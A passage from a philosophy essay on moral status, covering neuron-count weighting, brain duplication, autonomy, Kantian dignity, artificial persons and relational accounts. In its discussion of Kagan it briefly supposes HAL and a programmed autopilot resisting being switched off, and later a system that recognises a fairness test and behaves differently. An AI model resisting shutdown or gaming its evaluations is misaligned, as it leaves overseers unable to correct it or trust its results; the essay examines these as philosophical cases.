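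| Chicken | 0.22 billion | – | 0.0026 | – |

The elephant and human figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), which examined one adult male elephant. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) examined one pig and one young giraffe, counting the neurons in half of each brain and doubling the result. The chicken figure is Shriver's. Chickens have no entry for the cortex because birds lack the layered cortex that mammals have.

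Shriver illustrates weighting by neuron count with a choice between helping 10 people and helping 5,000 chickens, where each individual helped gains 2 units of welfare. A person has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so each unit of chicken welfare counts for 1/390 of a human unit. The people's gains are worth 20 and the chickens' are worth 10,000/390, or about 25.6, so we should help the chickens. (Shriver gives the chickens' total as 12.82, half the correct figure, and so favours the people.) If there were fewer than 3,900 chickens, we should help the people.

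Economists usually leave animals out of their calculations, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. Shriver thinks neuron counts would probably improve on this. Any estimate less than twice the true weight is closer to the truth than zero is, so the table's whole-brain figure for a pig, 0.026, is better than zero unless a pig's true weight is below 0.013. Many other methods would also be better than zero, including a rough guess.

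### Problems with neuron counts

Elephants are the most obvious problem for weighting animals by neuron count. If we count neurons in the whole brain, an elephant matters three times as much as a person. Counting only neurons in the cerebral cortex would avoid this, and would make a person worth about three elephants. There is some independent reason to do so, because 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that many of them may process information from the trunk or from very low-pitched calls. But the cerebellum also contributes to thinking, so we can't just ignore it. And if we choose the cortex mainly because it ranks people above elephants, the count is no longer evidence that people should rank higher.

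The agreement with common opinion is also less impressive when the comparison is numerical. By the whole-brain count, a person is worth about 39 pigs or 390 chickens. Rethink Priorities describes a survey of 50 people by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the median answers were close to this, at 35 pigs and 500 chickens. But when one of his readers repeated the survey with 263 people, the medians were 5 pigs and 25 chickens. Even perfect agreement would prove little if people's opinions are biased. Shriver notes that a ranking by cuteness would also put chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens and chickens above shrimp.

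The number of neurons is also just one of several influences on how much a brain can process. Others are the connections between neurons, the distances between them, the speed of their signals and the energy available. Some of these factors favour small brains, where signals have less far to travel and neurons may be able to fire more often. Shriver concludes that the best measure would be how much information the relevant parts of a brain can process in a given time. Nobody can currently measure that for a whole brain, whereas the main attraction of neuron counts is that they can be measured.

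Evidence from human pain gives little support to the idea that more neurons mean stronger feelings. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in certain areas, but chronic pain is more commonly associated with a loss of volume in pain-related areas. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues published a method for detecting acute physical pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy. It relied on decreases in activity in some areas as well as increases in others. Such scans also do not allow researchers to conclude that one person is in more pain than another because more of her neurons are active. The number of neurons in the cortex varies by 100% or more between people, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, but nobody proposes giving more weight to the pain of people who have more of them.

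This evidence is limited. People differ little from one another compared with how much a person differs from a chicken, so a proxy that fails within a species could still be useful across species. But its defenders would then need other evidence that it tracks the strength of feelings, and Shriver finds surprisingly few explicit arguments for that connection.

Shriver also imagines replacing one direct connection in a network of eight neurons with a chain of five more neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network would then have 62.5% more neurons but would respond to every input exactly as before. It seems implausible that this change could make a creature's pain matter 62.5% more.

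How convincing this is depends on what consciousness is. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in connecting sensations, other mental states and behaviour. They can say the longer chain plays the same role and therefore adds no feeling. Someone who thinks consciousness is identical to certain physical properties of the brain could reply that the extra neurons might contribute to it, whatever they do to the network's behaviour. But she would need to know that these neurons have the right properties, since many neurons seem to have nothing to do with pleasure or pain. Evolution tends to remove useless neurons, so real brains probably contain little of this padding.

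In summarizing its research, Rethink Priorities says that neuron counts should not be the sole proxy for moral weight but cannot be dismissed entirely. It recommends combining them with evidence about particular capacities that affect welfare. This seems sensible when we know little about an animal's behaviour, but the neuron count adds less once we have good evidence of what the animal can feel and do. If we included it because animals with large brains tend to have those capacities, we would be counting the same evidence twice.

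### Duplicating a brain

Copying an entire brain would be a much larger change than adding five neurons. Bostrom imagines two brains in exactly the same physical state and asks whether there are two experiences or one. He calls the view that there are two Duplication, and uses Unification for the view that there is a single experience with two physical bases.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly by considering what Unification would permit. Suppose that someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so suffering gives no reason not to make it. Bostrom also thinks the universe is probably infinite. If it is, chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, and Unification would imply that nobody could ever cause additional pain, even by torture.

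Bostrom judges answers to a question about consciousness partly by which has better moral consequences. This may seem odd, but he replies that these consequences are part of what makes the question more than a dispute about words. He also argues that Unification would undermine the way we learn from observation and would make your own consciousness depend on whether an identical brain exists in a distant galaxy. This last point is the most persuasive because it does not rely on any moral view.

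If copying a brain doubles the experience, there must be some point in the process at which a second experience appears. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a computer could have experiences if it ran the right program, and imagines one built from copper wires. He divides the computer in two by the following steps:

1. The computer runs normally, with current passing along its wires.
2. We imagine a flat surface running lengthwise through every wire, and no current happens to cross it.
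3. We put a thin layer of insulation where the imaginary surface was.
4. We move the two halves apart and adjust the power so that each half runs as the whole did.

There is one experience at the start and two at the end. Imagining a surface between the two halves cannot create an experience, and neither can moving the halves apart once they already work independently. So the second experience must appear when the insulation is added. Before that, an obstruction in the upper half of a wire would have made the current flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would carry on regardless of what happened in the other. The number of experiences therefore depends on whether the two halves could operate independently, even if nothing ever makes them behave differently.

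So larger hardware does not automatically produce more experience. A computer with wires twice as thick has one experience, like the computer in the second step. The same is true if we double every small component but join the outputs of each pair before they reach the next. Each component does far too little to produce an experience by itself, and no larger part of the computer has an independent copy. If the duplicate circuits run separately for longer stretches, one of them will eventually be large enough to produce an experience on its own, and from then on that part of the experience exists twice.

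Bostrom's most surprising conclusion is that a computer with unreliable hardware can have a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one. Suppose that each component has only a certain probability of responding correctly, but by luck they all do so during one run of the program. If the components are almost perfectly reliable, the computer surely has the experience. If they respond entirely at random, it merely goes through the same states by accident. Bostrom thinks a sharp boundary between these cases would be arbitrary, so he accepts that there can be fractions of an experience in between. A fraction of a pain is just as intense as a whole one, but there is less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

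This is one way equally intense pains might differ in degree, although it is hard to believe. Bostrom himself considers the alternative that in such cases there is no fact about whether the computer has run the program. Animals' neurons are somewhat unreliable, but Bostrom's argument gives no reason to think a pig's are less reliable than a person's.

Duplication does not support a higher status for complex beings either. If a computer produces two separate pains of 10 units each, the total is 20 units because there are two pains, and a unitarian can count both without giving either extra weight.

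Some people suspect that a large brain contains many smaller conscious systems, which would be a reason to give weight to neuron counts. The argument usually relies on a small probability that the number of these systems is very large. If there is a 1% chance that a human brain contains 10,000 conscious subsystems, the expected number is at least 100, which could easily dominate a comparison with a small animal. But other unlikely possibilities favour small animals. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, suggests that the proportion of a brain's neurons active during pain might matter more than the number, in which case a simple creature could suffer more than a person. Rethink Priorities recommends against acting on the idea of conscious subsystems, because on standard functionalist views a group of neurons is very unlikely to have the connections to sensation, other mental states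 and behaviour that make a state conscious, even if the group does something complicated.

### How understanding changes pain

The abilities that come with a complex mind affect how much a being suffers. Jones quotes Singer's list of mental powers that "make a difference" in normal adult humans, including anticipation, more detailed memory and greater knowledge of what is happening. One of Singer's examples is a policy of kidnapping people from public parks for painful experiments. Everyone who heard about it would be afraid to visit a park, and that fear would be further suffering, beyond that of the people taken. If rabbits were taken instead, the other rabbits would not know enough to be afraid.

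But Singer also describes cases in which understanding reduces suffering. Soldiers can tell a prisoner of war that they will search and hold him but not hurt him, and that he will go home when the war ends. Nobody can reassure a wild animal this way, so it may be as terrified of someone trying to catch it as of someone trying to kill it. Understanding increases suffering when the news is bad and reduces it when the news is good. A patient who learns that her pain will last for the rest of her life may suffer more than a dog with the same condition, but she may suffer less than the dog if she learns that the pain will stop by Friday.

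A single event can involve both effects. Suppose that having a tooth removed causes a person and a dog 10 units of pain each. The person also suffers 6 units of dread during the week before. The dog feels no dread, but it suffers 9 units of terror at the clinic because it doesn't understand what is happening. The dog's total is 19 and the person's is 16. If the person had to wait a second week and dreaded it just as much, her total would be 22 and she would be worse off than the dog.

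Intelligence may also help people cope with pain once it has started. Shriver cites psychological research from the 1970s to support the idea that people can use their minds to blunt intense experiences, and notes that less sophisticated animals may be unable to do so. He adds that suffering may not consistently rise or fall with cognitive complexity. A creature with very few neurons might be incapable of suffering, a somewhat more complex one might suffer more, and a highly intelligent one might have ways to reduce its suffering.

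The biological function of pain also doesn't suggest that simple animals feel it less. Tatjana Višak argues that good and bad feelings reflect how much an animal's circumstances help or threaten its chances of surviving and reproducing, compared with its other options. A threat to a beetle can be as serious for the beetle as any threat to a person is for the person. If the beetle's feelings represent the threat in a similar way, its worst pain could be as bad as ours. That is a large assumption, and it is far from certain that beetles feel anything, but the view that simple animals feel less pain also rests on an assumption.

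Brouwer and van der Deijl suggest that memory and dread make a person's worst states worse than a mouse's. This may hold for torture but not for a short illness, so we have to look at the particular harm to know whether the person or the mouse suffers more.

### What complexity adds beyond welfare

Dread and terror are forms of suffering, so unitarians and hierarchists can agree that they count. If Tooley or McMahan is right, complexity plausibly also affects how wrong it is to kill. It is harder to say whether complexity makes an equal pain matter more.

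Suppose a woman takes a drug that removes her ability to plan, speak or think about herself for ten minutes. It leaves her feelings unchanged, and she will remember nothing afterwards. During those ten minutes she burns her hand on a stove. If cognitive complexity makes pain matter more, and only her complexity at the time counts, then the burn matters less because she took the drug. That is very hard to accept, because her hand hurts exactly as much as it would have without the drug.

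A hierarchist can reply that status depends on a being's long-term capacities, which the woman still has even though she cannot use them for ten minutes. This gives a more acceptable answer about the burn, but it brings back the problem of relevance, because her abilities do not affect what she feels during those ten minutes.

Tooley can handle the same case more easily. He can say that the woman keeps her right to life while the drug is working, because she would want to go on living if she could think about it.

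## Autonomy and self-directed goals as a reason to count more

If rights protect a being's control over what happens to it, as Tooley's defenders can say, we need to know how far different beings direct their own lives. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold, a dog looks for its ball, and a lawyer gives up her career because she no longer thinks it is worth having. Each pursues a goal in some sense, so anyone who says that self-direction raises moral status has to explain which sense they mean.

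### From thermostats to autonomy

The table lists five kinds of self-direction, from least to most demanding. Each example has the ability in its own row but, as far as we can tell, lacks the one in the next.

| Ability | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour | Responding to the surroundings in ways that tend to produce a certain result | A thermostat |
| Agency | Having preferences or goals and acting on them | A lizard looking for a warm rock |
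| Caring | Having an emotional attachment to someone or something | A two-year-old who is fond of her grandmother |
| Valuing | Judging that something is good and worth defending | A seven-year-old who thinks cheating is unfair |
| Autonomy | Setting one's own ends by reflection | An ordinary adult |

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska separates caring from merely desiring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that being able to care is enough for full moral status. A child who wants a biscuit stops wanting it once she has eaten it, but if she cares about her grandmother, she worries when her grandmother is ill, cheers up when she recovers and misses her when she goes home.

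Valuing something, unlike caring about it, requires an opinion about what is good. The philosopher Gary Watson pointed out that how strongly someone prefers a thing may not reflect how much she values it, or whether she values it at all. A smoker can crave a cigarette while seeing nothing good about smoking.

A seven-year-old has values, but she takes most of them from her family and friends. An autonomous adult can ask whether her aims are worth having and replace them if they are not. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) distinguish reflective agents, who can accept or reject their own desires, from rational agents, who can also ask whether those desires are justified and adopt principles to live by. They think these abilities make new moral claims possible. For example, a being that can think about its own and others' attitudes can have preferences about how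 others relate to it, and rational beings that can communicate can make agreements. They also think many animals have a limited ability to represent their own mental states and to plan, so an animal may not fit into a single row of the table.

A philosopher can base moral status on self-direction and still reject a hierarchy. If agency is enough for full status and more sophisticated agency adds nothing, a lizard and a lawyer have equal status. *The Agency Account of Moral Status* (Wilcox 2017) uses an account of this general kind to defend the equal moral status of humans and animals. A defender of hierarchy has to argue that some more demanding ability makes a moral difference of its own. Kant's argument that autonomy makes such a difference is the most influential.

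### Kant's argument from end-setting to dignity

Kant held that a being has dignity if it can set its own ends by practical reasoning. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, quote his statement that autonomy is "the ground of the dignity of a human and of every rational nature". Scholars disagree about how he reached this conclusion. On an influential reading by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, the argument runs roughly as follows:

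1. Someone who sets an end by reasoning takes it to be worth pursuing.
2. Most ends are not worth pursuing in themselves. They become so because a rational being chooses them.
3. So anyone who sets ends must treat her own capacity for rational choice as valuable, whatever anyone happens to want, since her ends get their value from it.
4. Every other rational being has the same reason to value her own capacity.
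5. Therefore, everyone must respect this capacity in all who have it.

Suppose someone spends years learning the cello. Nothing about cellos requires anyone to play them, so if her practice is worthwhile, it must be because she chose it. She must then accept that her choices can make things worth doing, and she cannot consistently deny that the choices of her neighbour, who breeds pigeons, can do the same.

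The second premise is doubtful. The cellist would probably say she took up the cello because music is beautiful, and that it was beautiful before she chose it. If she is right, her choice did not give music its value. A Kantian can reply that many things are beautiful, and only her choice explains why she should practise the cello rather than the violin. That seems right, but it gives her choices a much smaller role than the argument needs.

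The argument may also extend to animals, which Kant did not intend. When the cellist takes an aspirin for a headache, she treats her pain as worth relieving, and the pain would have been bad for her even if she had never reasoned about it. An animal's pain is bad for the animal in the same way. As Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note, Korsgaard herself has argued on Kantian grounds that people should treat all sentient animals as ends in themselves.

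Kant contrasts dignity with price. Anything with a price has an equivalent that could replace it. If someone loses a £20 umbrella, another umbrella or £20 makes up for it. A being with dignity has no equivalent, so nothing could make up for destroying it. If dignity came in amounts and one person had 10 units, enough of something else, or enough other people, would add up to 10 units, and she would have a price. This is why a Kantian rejects the argument that killing one person to save five is permissible because the dignity of five outweighs the dignity of one.

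This rules out exchanging one being's dignity for another's, but it doesn't rule out ranking them. A higher kind of dignity could always take precedence over a lower kind, and no number of lower beings would add up to a higher one. Kant instead rejects ranks among rational beings because they all have the capacity that grounds dignity. Arneson makes this harder to accept by imagining a being that, in its whole life, "can set just a few ends and make just a few choices". A Kantian has to say that this being has the same dignity as a person who sets many ends.

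Kant's view is a poor model for a hierarchy among animals because it puts every autonomous being on one level and allows people to treat all other beings as mere means. A dolphin and a hen would be equals only because neither had any status. The philosopher Warren Quinn makes the more modest claim that the capacity to will, his term for autonomy, is enough for rights of respect. Dogs, infants and people who will never be autonomous could therefore still count on some other basis.

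### Extra weight or extra claims

Kantian respect limits what people may do to an autonomous being, but this does not imply that the being's pain matters more. Suppose that a woman of 40 and a boy of seven catch the same painful illness. They suffer equally and for the same length of time, and the illness does not disrupt anything else in their lives. A doctor has one dose of a painkiller. If autonomy adds weight to all of a being's interests, the doctor should give the dose to the woman. Hardly anyone would agree, and most people would think that the doctor could choose either patient or should choose the boy.

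The result is just as odd with numerical weights. If the woman's pain has a weight of 1 and the boy's 0.7, he gets the painkiller only if his pain is more than about 1.4 times as bad as hers.

A hierarchist can say the boy is already above the threshold for full status. But he is not yet autonomous, so she would have to set the threshold at some lesser ability, such as valuing. She could also appeal to his potential to become autonomous, though it would be strange if the doctor's reason to relieve his pain today depended on what he will be able to do at 18.

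Autonomy does affect what the doctor may do. The doctor needs the woman's own consent, but for the boy she can get his parents' consent. Suppose the woman refuses the painkiller because it would make her drowsy and she wants to be alert when her sister visits. The doctor has to respect this, even if she is sure the woman would have a better day with the drug. If the boy refuses because he dislikes the taste, his parents may insist. The woman's claim to decide for herself explains this difference. Giving more weight to her pain cannot explain it, because that would give the doctor a stronger reason to override her refusal.

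A competent adult has a claim to decide for herself whether to take a pill, so hiding one in her food would wrong her, even if it did her good and she never found out. A dog has no such claim, so people may hide its pill in a piece of cheese.

A person's claim to make her own decisions can grow with her autonomy. A girl of 14 can reasonably insist on choosing her own friends, but perhaps not on refusing chemotherapy. As she gets better at weighing consequences, she is entitled to make more decisions herself. In this sense, moral consideration scales with autonomy, at least up to the level of an ordinary adult. But greater autonomy only entitles her to more control over her life and doesn't make her pain matter more.

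### HAL and the thermostat

The people and animals in these cases all have feelings, but Kagan thinks agency would matter even without them. Suppose HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, feels nothing but has preferences about its mission and acts on them. According to Brouwer and van der Deijl, Kagan holds that turning HAL off forever would wrong it. Kagan also imagines robots from another planet that feel nothing but express deep concern for their offspring, and he takes that concern as a reason to count them. In *Agential value*, Delon builds on Kagan's discussion and treats agency as a source of welfare and moral status that does not depend on sentience.

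A lot depends on what it takes to have a preference. Kagan favours a behavioural account, on which a desire is a disposition to act in ways that, given one's beliefs, tend to bring about a certain state of affairs. A belief is roughly a representation of the world, and neither a belief nor a desire has to feel like anything.

Brouwer and van der Deijl respond with a dilemma. If beliefs and desires are only a matter of behaviour, far too many things have them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a thermostat has a very simple belief about the temperature and a very simple desire, which its owner sets. Moss grows away from the sun because it flourishes in damp, dark places, and more sophisticated plants send signals to one another and act on them. Yet Kagan does not think plants have moral standing. If having desires instead involves consciously wanting things, thermostats and plants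 have no desires, but neither does an unfeeling HAL.

Kagan could say that plants and thermostats have no minds, or that they do not care what happens to them. Brouwer and van der Deijl answer that it is hard to explain what a mind is, or what caring is, without mentioning experience. In correspondence with them, Kagan suggested instead that something has beliefs and desires only if it represents the world and interacts with varying circumstances in complex enough ways, a condition that HAL would meet but a thermostat would not. Brouwer and van der Deijl are not yet convinced that anyone can draw a principled, ethically relevant line between levels of complexity.

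Kagan's suggestion deals with the thermostat, and a blurred line between simple and complex systems is no worse than many other blurred lines. It is harder to explain why complexity should matter. An aircraft's autopilot represents altitude, speed and wind, and adjusts to changing weather, but pilots do not wrong it by switching it off. If HAL is different, this cannot be merely because HAL tracks more things. Kagan could point out that HAL also tries to stop the crew from disconnecting it. But a programmer could give the autopilot a routine that detects and blocks attempts to switch it off, and this would not seem to give pilots a duty to leave it on.

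Long and colleagues give a separate reason to think desires might matter without experience. It seems plausible that frustrated desires make a person's life go worse for her, even if she never finds out. On some views, an executor can harm a dead author in this way by burning the novel she wanted to publish. But the author had experiences and cared about the novel while she was alive, so the example does not show that a frustrated desire can be bad for something that has never experienced anything.

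### Conscious beings without pleasure or pain

Two cases from the philosopher David Chalmers help to separate goals, consciousness, and pleasure and pain. *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, which accompanies his 80,000 Hours podcast interview, describes a runaway trolley that is about to kill a conscious human. You can divert it onto a track where it will kill five zombies instead. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. If you spill hot coffee on it, it jumps but feels no pain. Many people think you should divert the trolley.

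This judgement counts against Kagan's view of HAL. The zombies plan, adapt and plead for their lives exactly as people do, so on a behavioural account they are agents as complex as any human. If agency were all that mattered, diverting the trolley would be wrong, because it would sacrifice five agents to save one. The case doesn't settle whether zombies count for nothing or for very little.

Chalmers's other case involves beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. As 80,000 Hours explains, they can see, hear and reflect on the world but cannot feel pleasure or pain. They may still have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping others. Chalmers thinks they matter morally. It seems wrong to kill a Vulcan scientist merely because she is in the way, even though she would not suffer and has no pleasures to lose.

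Vulcans seem to matter because they have both consciousness and goals. Without consciousness, a Vulcan would be a zombie, and without goals it would be like the being Kagan describes, which sees the colour blue and has no preferences about anything. Neither seems to count for much, if at all. Brouwer and van der Deijl similarly suggest that consciously wanting or longing for something gives a being moral standing, even if the wanting is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They count this as sentience, using the word broadly. If sentience is only the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, Vulcans lack it and are a counterexample to DeGrazia and Millum's view that only sentience gives a being moral standing.

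This counterexample depends on our ability to imagine Vulcans accurately. Anyone who hears that a scientist has devoted her life to a problem is likely to picture her as pleased by progress and disappointed by failure. A scientist with no such feelings is much harder to picture, and it is less clear that we would still object, for her own sake, to killing her. So the case gives us some reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt that only pleasure and pain matter.

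### Rawls's two moral powers

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a being with no experiences could have the same moral status as an ordinary adult. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted principles of justice that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could all accept. His account of what makes someone a person therefore avoids disputed claims about the mind or the soul. It requires two "moral powers", a sense of justice and the ability to form a conception of the good. Anyone who has both to a minimum degree is a full and equal member of society.

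Someone needs both powers to cooperate with others on fair terms. Others could not rely on her to keep to the terms if she lacked a sense of justice. If she had no conception of the good, she would have no aims for others to help or hinder, so nobody would need to justify anything to her.

Someone with a sense of justice understands fair principles, applies them to particular cases and is motivated by them. A shopkeeper who is honest only because cheats lose customers acts in line with honesty but is not motivated by it, and will stop being honest when cheating is more profitable. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that what matters for Rawls is whether someone would keep to fair principles even against her interests. A system without feelings could be reliable in this way. Testers could place it in a majority and then in a minority in simulated votes, and see whether it supported fair rules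 each time, although a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently.

Someone with a conception of the good can form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing in life. This view need not be about feelings. An artist might devote herself to her work without caring whether it makes her happy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a system without feelings could likewise devote itself to scientific research, and that it would benefit from money for computing power and from rights that protected its work.

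One objection is that nothing can be good for such a system, just as showing a profit is not good for a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this assumes a contested theory of welfare. They add that Rawls does not base citizens' claims on welfare, since he thinks the weight of a citizen's claim does not depend on how intensely she wants something. They also think it would be paternalistic to tell an agent that its considered aims are not really good for it.

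These replies are not fully convincing. The artist does not aim at happiness, but she can still be moved by her work and hurt by its failure. Her case shows that a conception of the good need not be about feelings, but not that a being without feelings can have a good. And we can only be paternalistic towards someone whose life can go well or badly for them, and whether this is true of a being without feelings is the point in dispute.

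Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have a stronger argument about fairness. Suppose that systems without feelings have worked alongside people for years, followed every fair rule and helped to produce much wealth. People then deny them any share because, without feelings, the systems do not really understand justice. Nothing the systems could say or do would change this. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what "real" understanding would add when the systems already do everything that fair cooperation requires. They also object to making anyone's status depend on an inspection of her inner life. Testing whether fellow citizens feel enough would be insulting, and humans could not prove their own sentience to everyone's satisfaction either.

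### Whether persons must be able to feel

Other philosophers accept a narrower claim about deliberation. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) describe the principle that beings whose capacity for conscious practical deliberation is at least equal to ours deserve at least equal rights, and say that deontologists and contract theorists, among others, commonly accept something like it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar in effect hold a version that doesn't require the deliberation to be conscious. Sentientists, who think that only beings with feelings have moral standing, want to require sentience as well.

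Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also argue against this requirement by imagining a system that has both moral powers but no feelings. An upgrade gives it the faintest sentience, about as much as a shrimp might have, and changes nothing else. If persons must be sentient, the upgrade turns something with no more status than a chair into a full citizen. They find this wildly disproportionate. Making status rise with the amount of sentience would be no better, because a person with partial anhedonia, whose experiences feel good or bad only faintly, would then count for less than other people.

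Sentientists can answer that a small change makes a large difference when it supplies a missing necessary condition. A will has no legal force until someone signs it. Signing takes a second, and the signature doesn't explain why one daughter gets the house and another gets the savings. Similarly, sentience could be necessary for being owed anything at all, while the moral powers explain what a person is owed. More sentience would not bring more status, so the person with partial anhedonia would have the same status as everyone else. If as little feeling as a shrimp has still seems too little, a sentientist can also require that the system's feelings be connected to its aims, so that it minds when its aims fail.

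This is probably the strongest sentientist answer. When a person loses her fair share, things are worse from her point of view, but a system with no experiences has no point of view from which anything could be worse. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say that this relies on a disputed theory, and that Rawls's account of persons has to avoid such theories. But leaving sentience out is also controversial. Citizens who were convinced that the systems felt nothing would have to share votes and income with them, and could reasonably ask for a justification that did not assume their view was wrong.

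On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account, Chalmers's zombies have both moral powers and are therefore persons, so diverting the trolley would kill five persons to save one. Anyone who would divert it has to reject that account. But the zombies have no experiences by stipulation, and in real life nobody could be sure of that. The objections to inspecting inner lives and to demanding impossible proof are good reasons to treat a fair and self-directed system as a person when we cannot tell what it feels. They give much less support to the claim that it would be a person even if it felt nothing.

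Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that present AI systems have the two moral powers. They think that language models know a lot about morality but are too inconsistent to act on it reliably. They also call it fanciful to suppose that today's systems could pursue a conception of the good as a person does over a lifetime. They doubt that a language model could ever have the powers on its own, or that the software that now gives models memory and tools is enough. They think developers would most likely have to produce the powers deliberately.

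Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that artificial persons, if they existed, would be our equals but would have different claims. They tentatively favour rethinking what persons owe one another over giving such systems every human right. An artificial person would need maintenance where a human needs health care. It might also be able to copy itself, which would complicate the rule of one person, one vote. If it made 10,000 identical copies before an election and merged them afterwards, it is unclear whether it should have 10,000 votes or one.

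## Relationships and dependence as a reason to count more

Unlike intelligence and autonomy, relationships require someone else. Some philosophers think relationships can give a being moral status or raise the status it already has. Others think they only create special duties for those in them.

### Four relational facts

Relational embeddedness covers several facts about a being that can come apart.

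| Relational fact | Example | What having more of it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Being cared about | A cat whose owner adores her | More people care, or they care more deeply |
| Belonging to a community | A guide dog that lives and works among people | Sharing more of the community's life |
| Depending on others | A hen that would starve if the farmer left | Needing help with more things, or having fewer sources of help |
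| Being able to relate to others | A hermit who could make friends but never does | Being capable of closer relationships |

All four can come in degrees, although membership in some communities, such as citizenship in a country, is all-or-nothing. Being someone's child, which matters in several of these accounts, is also all-or-nothing.

It would be strange if status simply rose with any of the four. If it rose with the amount of love a being receives, a popular singer would count for more than a widower with one friend. If it rose with dependence, a man who broke his leg would count for more until it healed. Community has the same problem. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, discusses the philosopher Stephen Mulhall's idea that others have claims on us as "fellow creatures" who share our way of life. Mulhall allows that animals are fellow creatures in a weaker sense. McMahan replies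 that if claims grow with how much we share, seriously ill people in a distant tribe with an unfamiliar language and culture have a weaker claim on us than people like ourselves who suffer a lesser misfortune.

### Being someone's child

The philosopher Eva Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, who has a severe cognitive disability and cannot speak or walk unaided. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay recalls that the director of Sesha's residence once saw staff wheeling Sesha from the bathroom to her bedroom wrapped only in a towel. The director called this an offence to Sesha's dignity and had a more private room prepared for her. Kittay agreed, although she could not be sure that Sesha minded. She therefore looked for a basis for dignity other than the ability to make choices.

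Her answer is that each of us is "some mother's child". A mother, in this sense, is any man or woman who takes responsibility for a dependent being and treats its wellbeing as bound up with their own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who care for others have intrinsic worth.
2. Someone who devotes herself to another being for its own sake passes this worth on to it.
3. Nobody survives infancy without receiving care.
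4. Therefore, everyone who has survived infancy has this worth.

Kittay gives relationships a central place in morality, but she does not make moral status scale with them. She insists that dignity has no degrees, so a child with two devoted parents has no more of it than a child with one. She also thinks that animals have dignity, neither greater nor less than ours, but that respecting it requires different treatment. Respecting a tiger's dignity may mean giving it room to hunt, while respecting a person's means making sure she has shelter.

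The second step is difficult because Kittay says both that caring for someone confers worth on them and that only a being with intrinsic value deserves such devotion. If the worth is there before the care, the care is not its source. Kittay holds that care confers and acknowledges worth at once. But a father who gets up at three in the morning for his newborn daughter would probably say that he does it because she already matters.

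Bonnie Steinbock gives relationships a smaller role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that being someone's child only enhances a status that has another basis. On such a view, consciousness alone might give a being weak rights not to be harmed, and those rights would have full strength if the being were also someone's child. One advantage is that a being nobody has ever cared for still counts. A hierarchist might also want relationships to play this role, since two beings with the same mind can then have different statuses.

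### Relationships a being could have

Other accounts tie moral consideration to the relationships a being can have. Delon's *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (2015) quotes Elizabeth Anderson's claim that moral considerability "depends, deeply, on the kind of relations" a creature can have with us. Anderson holds that a creature can have rights against someone only if the two can adjust to each other. A rat cannot do this with most people, so it has no right that they refrain from killing it. It might be able to do so with someone who loves rats, and could then gain rights against that person. A creature that can accommodate people and belongs to human society, such as a dog, has rights to help and to freedom from interference, though these may be weaker than a person's.

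Anderson's condition helps explain why people can live with dogs more easily than with rats, but it is less clear that it determines who has rights. A delirious man who attacks his nurses cannot adjust to them either. They may have to restrain him, but he still has rights, and they may use no more force than they need. Similarly, someone whose house is full of rats could be justified in killing them even if rats had rights.

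Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum start from the way people learn. A beginner at the piano who slowly picks out a few notes is already doing an incomplete version of what a pianist does, because she is learning to play. In the same way, a baby who takes turns smiling with her mother is doing an incomplete version of following a rule. Two conditions have to hold:

- It must be reasonable for the person rearing the child to aim at the child's acquiring sophisticated abilities, or at least to use that goal as a standard when choosing more modest aims.
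- What the child does must be a workable way of pursuing the aim.

A dog may take turns just as well as a baby, but it can flourish without ever reasoning as adults do, so it would not be reasonable to rear it by the standards of adult reasoning. A baby and a dog with equal mental abilities can therefore differ in status. The baby has the higher status even if no one is rearing her now, as long as she is able to take part in a rearing relationship. Jaworska and Tannenbaum argue that this ability raises her status, but they do not claim that it gives her full moral status.

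Drawing on ideas about community from sub-Saharan Africa, Thaddeus Metz holds that a being's moral status depends on its capacity for communal relationships. In these relationships, people identify with one another, thinking of themselves as "we" and taking part in joint projects. They also show solidarity by caring about one another's good and helping. A being has full moral status if it can both relate to others in this way and have others relate to it, and partial status if others can relate to it but it cannot relate to them. For example, people can look after an injured pigeon and care how it fares, although it cannot do the same for them. They cannot do this for a stone, because nothing is good or bad for it.

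Metz's account comes closest to making moral status scale with relationships, but it makes status scale with a being's capacity for relationships, not with the ones it has. Taking in a pigeon therefore doesn't raise its status, and a person whose friends move away keeps the same status as before.

### McMahan's impartiality objection

McMahan agrees that relationships matter, as when a father has an extra reason not to harm his own child. He calls this an agent-relative reason because it applies only to people in the relationship, whereas the reasons that come from moral status are agent-neutral. His objection to relational accounts is:

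1. A being's moral status gives reasons to every moral agent.
2. A relationship gives reasons only to those who are in it.
3. Therefore, a relationship cannot be the source of a being's moral status.

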